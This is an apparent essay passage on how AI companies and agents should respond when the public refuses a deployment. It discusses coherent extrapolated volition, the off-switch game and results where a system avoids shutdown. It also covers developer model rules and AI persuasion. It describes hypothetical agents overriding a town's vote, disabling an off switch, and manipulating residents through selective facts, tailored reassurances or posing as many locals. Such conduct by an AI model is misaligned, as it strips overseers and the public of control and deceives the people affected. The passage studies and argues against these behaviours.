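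Meeting all three conditions still doesn't give the company permission. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that a more zealous colleague will take it if he declines. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. The example shows that a worse rival isn't the only thing that matters, though it doesn't prove that George should refuse.

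AI companies argue that the industry would keep building powerful AI even if one of them stopped. Anthropic has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help for Anthropic to stop by itself if competitors raced ahead.

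Kaplan may be right about what one company can achieve. But Anthropic's rivals can say the same about Anthropic, and every strong model that one company releases gives the others a reason to hurry, so the companies are contributing to the race they describe. If each would stop provided the others did, they need a common rule and a way to check compliance. If some would break the rule to get ahead, they also need someone to enforce it.

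American architects addressed a similar worry with a professional rule. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes a campaign, begun in 2003, to stop architects from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Its opponents said less humane designers would take the work. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing such spaces. The ban doesn't cover architects outside the institute, but a member who turns down such a job no longer has to worry that another member will accept it.

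Governments can bind everyone within their borders, but not everyone outside them. Make Sunsets, a geoengineering company, ended its operations in Mexico after the government said it would prohibit geoengineering, but it still launches balloons elsewhere. A national rule on superintelligence would have the same gap, because a company abroad could build a system that affects everyone. This is a reason to seek an international agreement, and perhaps for a company not to stop alone while others continue, but not a reason to ignore the public's refusal.

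If a company says that competition forces it to go ahead despite the public's refusal, it should want a rule that binds its competitors too, and its political spending shows whether it does. A company that pays to defeat every such rule can't use competition as an excuse. A company might sincerely oppose a state law because it wants a national one, but then it should be able to say which national rule it would accept.

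### What a deployer can do

A company can respond to a refusal without giving up its plans. The easiest response is to publish an answer, which might take a few weeks of staff time. This gives the public a hearing if the company replies to the reasons people gave and could still change its plans. If it has already signed the contracts, its answer is closer to an announcement. IHRB complains that communities are often consulted but not heard, because companies collect their views without sharing any power.

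The next step is to pause, which is the least that a presumption requires. If the taxis would prevent eight crashes a year, a three-month pause would allow about two of them, but a company can usually justify the pause if it needs the time to check its figures and talk to residents.

If the deployment is separable, the company can exempt the people who object. Before Google launched Street View in Germany in 2010, it let households ask for their homes to be blurred, and about 244,000 did, or around 3 percent of households in the 20 cities covered. The service went ahead for everyone else. The blurring still affected other people, because one tenant's request could blur a whole block of flats. The taxi company can't exempt a pedestrian from sharing the road with its cars, so it would have to consider the other responses.

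Changing the design usually costs more, but it can remove the reason for the refusal. Prospect describes an MIT team that was trying to improve software for predicting how defendants would behave if released before trial. Community organisers persuaded one member, Chelsea Barabas, that the work would support an unjust system. The team instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

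If the public's refusal creates a presumption against deployment, a redesign can meet the conditions for overcoming it, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether it does. If the taxi company decides to run only at night and pay displaced drivers, it should put that offer to the town before starting the new service. If the refusal is a veto, a redesign only entitles the company to ask again.

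Withdrawal is usually the most expensive response. A company must withdraw if the public's refusal counts as a veto, or if it counts as a presumption against deployment and the company can't meet the conditions. Withdrawal can be the wrong response to a weaker refusal, because the people who wanted the service lose it too. A company also shows little respect for refusal if it leaves one town for a poorer one with less power to object.

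A developer with a half-built data centre and large loans might lose more from a year's pause than from installing a different cooling system. But its own spending doesn't weaken the residents' refusal, especially if it started building before it asked them.

### Letting the public stop a system

All these responses leave the decision with the company unless someone else has the power to stop it. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that people affected by AI should have a right to help govern it. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation into four levels. At the lowest, people are only consumers who can fill in a feedback form. At the second, companies take some advice from users, and at the third, governments set rules. At the top, citizens control the system, for example through assemblies that oversee its deployment and trusts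 that own its training data.

Mushkani and colleagues recommend local AI councils that would start as advisers and could gain the power to decide. In this report's terms, a council would begin with a hearing and might later get a presumption or a veto. They expect critics to say that councils would lack expertise or act on local prejudice. They reply that councils can work alongside national regulation, and that in fields like aviation, specialists would still set the technical requirements while the public chose the aims.

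The paper also reviews nine projects that involved the public in AI. In one, donors, volunteers and charities helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food, and tests on past data suggested it would send more to poorer areas. In another, Māori communities set rules for who could use their language data, which comes close to a power to refuse. But many of the projects shared knowledge more than power, and the paper describes none in which residents could shut down a system already in use.

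*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how a city could add that power. The proposal draws on work with community organisations in Montréal. In one project, 12 residents rated photographs of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity, and a model trained on those ratings scored 45,000 images. In another, residents compared pictures of public spaces made by an image generator before and after researchers tuned it to local preferences. They preferred the tuned version in 700 of 2,100 comparisons and the original in 300, and chose neither in the other 1,100. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral answers as a reason to review a system rather than as permission to go ahead.

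Under the proposal, standing groups of residents could recommend that the city pause a system or return to an earlier version. Reasons to pause would include use beyond the approved purpose and clusters of complaints that suggest systematic harm. A council committee would have to approve any wider use, and residents could complain and appeal. *The urban right to AI* (2026), Mushkani's doctoral thesis, adds that cities should recommission their AI systems periodically. Each system would need fresh approval to continue, so residents wouldn't have to campaign each time they wanted to end one.

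The residents' groups could recommend a pause but not order one, so they would have only a hearing. The approval requirement is stronger and works more like a presumption. Montréal residents have tried the rating and comparing, but the stopping powers are still a proposal, and Mushkani leaves whether cities would use them to later research.

Some American cities already have such powers over surveillance. More than 20 cities and states have banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, according to Prospect, though some later reversed their decisions. In 2019 San Francisco banned its departments from using it and required them to get the elected supervisors' approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the approval rule, letting the police try new tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

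## What should an aligned AI system do when the public says no?

A city that wants to stop an AI system usually deals with the people who run it. But companies now give AI agents jobs that last for days, so an agent may learn that the public has refused a system before any manager does. Suppose the taxi company uses an agent to run its expansion and lets it apply for permits, rent depots and send out cars. The agent reads on the council's website that the town has voted against the taxis by 12,000 to 9,000 in an advisory vote. It also has good evidence that the taxis would prevent eight injury crashes a year.

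Even if the agent is aligned, that doesn't settle what it should do. The town doesn't want the taxis now but might be glad of them later. It also isn't clear that the agent serves the town at all, since it takes its orders from the company.

### What the system is aligned to

The vote means something different for each thing a system could align with. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020): instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values.

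If the agent follows the company's instructions or intentions, the vote matters only as far as the company cares about it. If it serves the residents' interests, it would count the crashes and the lost jobs, and treat the vote as a clue to how much people mind. An agent that follows revealed preferences, the ones people show by what they choose, might discount the vote if no-voters happily took driverless taxis in the next town. Ideal preferences are what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. An agent that follows these would give little weight to a no-voter who wrongly believes that the taxis crash more than human drivers, but a lot to one who knows the record and still prefers human drivers. An agent that follows moral values would first need a view on whether overriding a vote is wrong in itself.

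Ideal preferences are the most troublesome of these for a public that refuses, because a system that appeals to them can claim to be doing what people want while doing what they just voted against.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes a goal for a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

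A superintelligence would do the same for everyone. It would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how far a prediction is from a person's present views. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained the mistake, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he couldn't understand what he supposedly wants.

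A system built this way could override a refusal for two reasons. First, it can give people's present decision less weight than a prediction that they would later be horrified by it. Yudkowsky thought direct voting worked badly because people's decisions don't match their volitions, and he expected voting to take over only once people had grown wise enough. Second, a strong and consistent wish held by 10 percent of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. The 9,000 who wanted taxis could therefore prevail over the 12,000 who didn't, if they cared more and had thought about it more clearly.

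Yudkowsky knew that this was dangerous and proposed several safeguards. He thought people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles it, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. He thought that different precautions apply to a much more powerful system. His example is a genie who warns Fred that a wish is dangerous but grants it when he insists, which Yudkowsky considered hardly better than shooting Fred. But that genie ought to decline a request, and it doesn't follow that the genie may do something to Fred that he has refused. Similarly, JJ's carers could decline to feed him sweets but couldn't have forced soft food on him.

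Another safeguard is to require much more agreement for steering people towards a particular future than for keeping them out of one. The system should be conservative about saying yes and "listen carefully for 'no'". That "no" comes largely from people's predicted future selves. If those selves wanted the taxis, the rule would give the actual voters only some protection, by requiring more agreement to launch the service than to leave things alone. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky became unsure whether the rule belonged in the starting design.

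If people's predicted wishes are too chaotic to interpret, the system should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The programmers could also appoint a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who reviews the predicted outcome and answers with a single yes or no. The programmers may switch the system off until the final launch, but they may not adjust it to suit themselves. These are real checks, but they give the veto to a judge and a few programmers.

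Yudkowsky's reason for not letting everybody inspect the outcome and vote was that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of America in 2000, including marriages between black and white people. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. The example is persuasive because many of the things those Americans would have refused were other people's basic rights. Christiano's theory of democracy also denies majorities authority over those rights. The example is much less persuasive when a town refuses AI because it would rather keep its taxi drivers.

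### Why a predicted yes isn't a yes

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in the 1970s, when writing about hypothetical social contracts. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is not even a weak form of contract.

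Yudkowsky could reply that he is predicting what people would choose if they knew more, not less, which is more like telling the man on Monday what his painting will fetch. That makes the prediction better evidence of what is good for them, but it still isn't their agreement. A woman's friends may know for certain that she would accept a marriage proposal, but she isn't engaged until she accepts one.

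Predicted consent is appropriate in emergency trials, where the patients can't answer, but the town's residents have already said no. If the agent is sure they would say yes after hearing some fact, it can tell them and ask again. If they still say no, the prediction was wrong or it assumed a bigger change in them than a briefing could produce.

A further weakness of predicting later gratitude is that a system can help cause that gratitude. After five years of driverless taxis, the old drivers will have moved away and people will have arranged their lives around the new service. Most residents may then be glad of it, but many would perhaps have been equally glad of five more years with human drivers. If residents would come to endorse whichever future they got, their endorsement gives the system no reason to choose one over the other.

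### The off-switch game

A different approach avoids predicting a better-informed public and asks when a system should let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to her. It wants whatever is good for her but doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. It moves first and has three options:

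1. It can act at once, without letting her intervene, and the result is *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, and the result is 0.
3. It can tell her its plan and wait. If she allows the action, the result is *U*, and if she switches the robot off, the result is 0.

Suppose she knows *U* and always judges correctly. She allows the action if *U* is positive and blocks it if *U* is negative, so waiting yields the larger of *U* and 0, with an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait must make the same choice whether *U* is positive or negative, so it can expect at most max(E[*U*], 0), which is never more than the expected value of waiting.

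Suppose the action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does twice as well by letting her block the action, even though it was already 80 percent sure that she would benefit.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose she misjudges either action with probability *e*. She then allows the good action with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 8(1 − *e*), and allows the bad one with probability *e*, which contributes −4*e*. Waiting is now worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third.

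The same threshold determines what the robot should do after she refuses. If she errs 10 percent of the time, the probability that the action is good and she refuses it is 0.08, and the probability that it is bad and she refuses it is 0.18. Her refusal therefore raises the chance that the action is bad from 20 percent to about 69 percent and lowers its expected value from 4 to about −11, so the robot should stop. If she erred 40 percent of the time, the expected value after a refusal would still be positive, and the robot would go ahead.

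The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it still obeys a no |
| --- | --- |
| 80 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 percent | 18 percent |
| 95 percent | 10 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 percent |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the result in the last row, that a robot certain of *U* will defer only to a person who never errs. They think this can be reasonable, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

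They also studied a more realistic case than a fixed error rate, in which the person mostly errs when little is at stake. In one version, she wrongly blocks the good action 27 percent of the time but wrongly allows the very bad one only 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and errors and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

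The model leaves out other sources of information about *U*. If the robot had one, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. A system that could read a town's messages and medical records would be in roughly that position. Researchers call the general problem *fully updated deference*, meaning that once a system has learned all it can from people, it has no further use for their objections. Private information can have a similar effect. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the person and the system each see only part of the situation, the best policy is sometimes for the system to avoid shutdown, even though the person is perfectly rational.

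### Refusal as evidence and refusal as a right

In the off-switch game, a refusal matters because it gives the robot evidence about *U*, the value of its action to the human. This is a mathematical version of the welfare argument for obeying patients. It has the same limit, because a system that knew it was right would have no reason to stop.

A right to refuse would hold even then. Ms B's doctors had to switch off her ventilator whether or not they thought she was mistaken. To build such a right into a system, its designers would have to give it a rule to stop when the right people tell it to, whatever it calculates, rather than rely on uncertainty alone.

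If a robot is 99 percent sure that acting would help and the person errs 10 percent of the time, acting yields 9.7 and always obeying her yields about 8.9. The rule therefore loses about 0.8, or 8 percent of the benefit. If the benefit is lives saved, somebody dies because of the rule, and a defender of overriding her can fairly ask why anyone should accept that.

One answer is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it reports 99 percent confidence when the true figure is 80 percent. Obeying then yields 6.8 and acting yields 4, so the rule gains 2.8. With these numbers, the rule is worth having if the chance that the robot is overconfident in this way exceeds about 22 percent. A perfectly calibrated system would already have allowed for that chance, but the people deciding whether to trust it can't easily check its calibration, especially on questions where it knows more than they do.

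That argument still treats refusal as evidence, but it applies to the system's design rather than to a single decision. Like the welfare ground in medicine, it would no longer be convincing if the system had a long, independently checked record, and a right to refuse would then have to rest on the self-government ground. Anyone who thinks the public has no claim beyond its own welfare should accept that a sufficiently reliable system may overrule it, and rejecting that conclusion means believing the public is entitled to decide even when it decides badly.

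### When there is no single U

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that serves one person, not a town of 50,000. They mention adding a second human as a question for later work, but doing so changes the result even if nobody makes mistakes.

Suppose each of the 9,000 yes-voters would gain 2 from the taxis and each of the 12,000 no-voters would lose 1. The town votes against the taxis even though the total is 9,000 × 2 − 12,000 × 1 = +6,000 and each voter has judged her own *U* perfectly. The vote shows that more people would lose than gain, but not how much each would lose or gain, so the guarantee that deferring never does worse no longer holds. If the goal is to maximize the total, the agent has a reason to overrule the town even if no voter was confused.

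But the totals depend on how the agent compares one person's gain with another's loss. It would have to decide how many of the blind resident's journeys equal a taxi driver's career, and whether the 29,000 people who didn't vote count the same as those who did. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, and no amount of data on the residents' wishes would settle them. An agent that answered them itself would be making a political decision for the town.

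Gabriel therefore thought that the main task for theorists was to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse on reflection despite their different beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. He considered three ways to do this. The first is to look for values that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose from behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing which position in society they will occupy. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or another method of social choice.

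Human rights would protect the herders at Fosen but probably don't settle whether a town should have driverless taxis. Behind the veil of ignorance, a resident who might turn out to be either an injured pedestrian or a taxi driver could well accept the taxis if the company compensated the drivers. That is a good argument to put to the town, but again it only predicts that residents would agree. Only the third method gives the actual vote a direct role, and it has the difficulties of voting, including deciding who belongs to the electorate. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a follow-up to Gabriel's paper, ties the legitimacy of any set of principles to people's right to speak about them and influence them. So even fair principles would lack some legitimacy if a system had worked them out by itself.

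### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. Both companies try hard to stop a model from overriding people on its own initiative, but their rules give little guidance on what it should do when the public refuses a deployment.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from *operators* (businesses that build products on it) and from users. It should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. It must not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. If it disagrees, it may object or decline to help, but it may not use deception or sabotage. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making the final say on safety because current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible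 for Claude, not because of any special wisdom of the company.

The constitution also covers the wider public. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) highlighted the requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity. Claude must also refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. To judge whether power is legitimate, it should consider whether people gained it by a fair process, remain accountable, and act openly. A company would clearly fail that test if it hid its crash figures before the referendum or tampered with the count, but it might pass if it lawfully ignored an advisory vote. The constitution does ask Claude to take seriously the views of people who would object.

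OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its other instructions, then those of developers and users. Text that a model reads on a web page has no authority of its own, so the taxi agent should treat a referendum result on a council website as information rather than an order. It should obey a binding ban, though, because the top-level rules are meant to keep models from breaking the law.

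The same document says models shouldn't decide for themselves what is good for people. A model "should never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity" unless someone instructs it to. It must stay within the scope of work its user agreed to, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest, and it may not enforce morality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

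OpenAI revised the rules in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values and asks models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new section requires models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI still writes the rules, developers direct applications within them and users direct the work, but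 the public has no comparable role.

Under either company's rules, whether the taxi agent respects the vote depends largely on its employer. If the employer decides to respect the vote, the agent may not launch the service on its own, even if it has worked out that eight crashes are at stake. If the employer lawfully orders a launch, the agent may raise the vote as an objection but would then most likely help, although Claude has more room to decline. "Human oversight" in these documents mainly means oversight by the developer and its customers, so it protects the town much better against an agent that acts without permission than against one that follows an order to override the vote.

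One argument for leaving things this way is that a model that obeyed every public it read about would be easy to manipulate with a fake petition, and it would have to decide which crowds count as a public. Developers and their customers, by contrast, are identifiable and subject to the law. But the public then depends on companies to listen. OpenAI has made some effort to do so. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. The survey led to some changes in the rules, but OpenAI chose which ones to adopt. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticizes Anthropic's document for including little about how anyone will hold the company to it. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, thinks aspirations may not help users who have no recourse.

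### Should a system act on its own reading of the public?

Votes are a crude measure of what people want, as the confusing ballot in Richland County showed. A system that had talked to every resident for an hour might learn more about what the town wants than any referendum could show. If accuracy were all that mattered, it would make sense to let the system act on what it had learned.

The residents would have no good way to check the AI system's impression of 50,000 conversations, though, as they could check a vote by recounting the ballots. People whose opinions it got wrong couldn't easily prove the error, and if many towns used the same model, it might make the same error in all of them. Voting is also something people do, so residents whose opinions a machine has estimated, even correctly, haven't had the equal say that, for Christiano, gives a vote its authority.

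Officials also have to answer for how they act on a vote. When League City's council agreed to follow its residents' vote on cameras, everyone knew the council was responsible for keeping that promise. If an AI agent announced that the town had really wanted the cameras, it would be unclear whom voters should hold responsible.

A system's reading of public opinion can still help the people who decide. If the taxi agent suspects that many residents misunderstood the ballot, it should tell the company and the council, show its evidence and suggest another vote. If nobody has held a vote and the agent finds strong opposition, it should report that before it rents a depot. Both reports give people a reason to ask the public and leave the answer to the public. The agent also shouldn't secretly obstruct a lawful launch because it senses that the town is unhappy, since it could be wrong and the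 9,000 people who want the taxis have a claim as well.

This division of labour works only where institutions exist. No body can hold a worldwide vote on superintelligence, and many people living under dictatorships can't vote freely on anything. The temptation to use a system's own estimate is strongest in these cases, but so is the danger, because no institution could correct it afterwards. Yudkowsky's project was meant for roughly this situation, and he advised his followers not to get distracted by politics. *SIAI CV critique*, an early reply, pointed out that ignoring politics wouldn't prevent other people from building superintelligence by other means. It also predicted that anyone who asked voters to stop AI would probably lose, because the benefits to voters would be so great. The 2026 polls suggest that the argument is much closer than it predicted.

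### Talking people out of a refusal

A system that may not override a refusal could still try to change it, and doing so can be entirely proper. If an agent knew the town had misread the crash figures and kept quiet, it would fail the town much as Rena Truman's doctor failed her. The constitution expresses the hope that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too.

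AI systems are already quite good at changing minds. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade voters to support particular candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved opposition voters by about ten percentage points. The chatbots also shifted opinion in Massachusetts on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. They persuaded mostly by offering facts and evidence, but some of their claims were false. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot, so the effects on a busy public may be smaller.

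The off-switch game shows why this matters even if the system means well. In the earlier example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting without asking has an expected value of 4. If the robot can persuade the person to allow the action 90 percent of the time, whether it is good or bad, waiting for her answer is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Because of the persuasion, her answer no longer depends on *U*, so the robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to consult her.

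A system can do this without lying. The taxi agent could tell worried parents about the cyclists it would spare and never mention the drivers' jobs. It could find out what each resident fears and offer each a different reassurance, so that neighbours never discuss the same claim. It could also post as a hundred enthusiastic locals, or keep raising the subject until people are too tired to object. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". As a check, Anthropic's constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

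Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the problem by having his superintelligence say nothing. He thought people would stop working out their own views if they argued with a machine that predicted their better selves, so the machine should "shut up and help". But a system that acts without explaining itself doesn't even give the public a chance to be heard.

A better arrangement would let the system talk to residents but limit how it does so. The council, rather than the taxi company, could choose the assistant that answers residents' questions. Everyone could see the same answers and know who paid for them, and the assistant could give the best case against the taxis as readily as the case for them. Researchers could check whether it helped people on both sides get the facts right, since an assistant that only moved people towards yes would look more like an advertisement. Even if enough residents changed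 their minds, the agent could not send any taxis until residents had voted for them.
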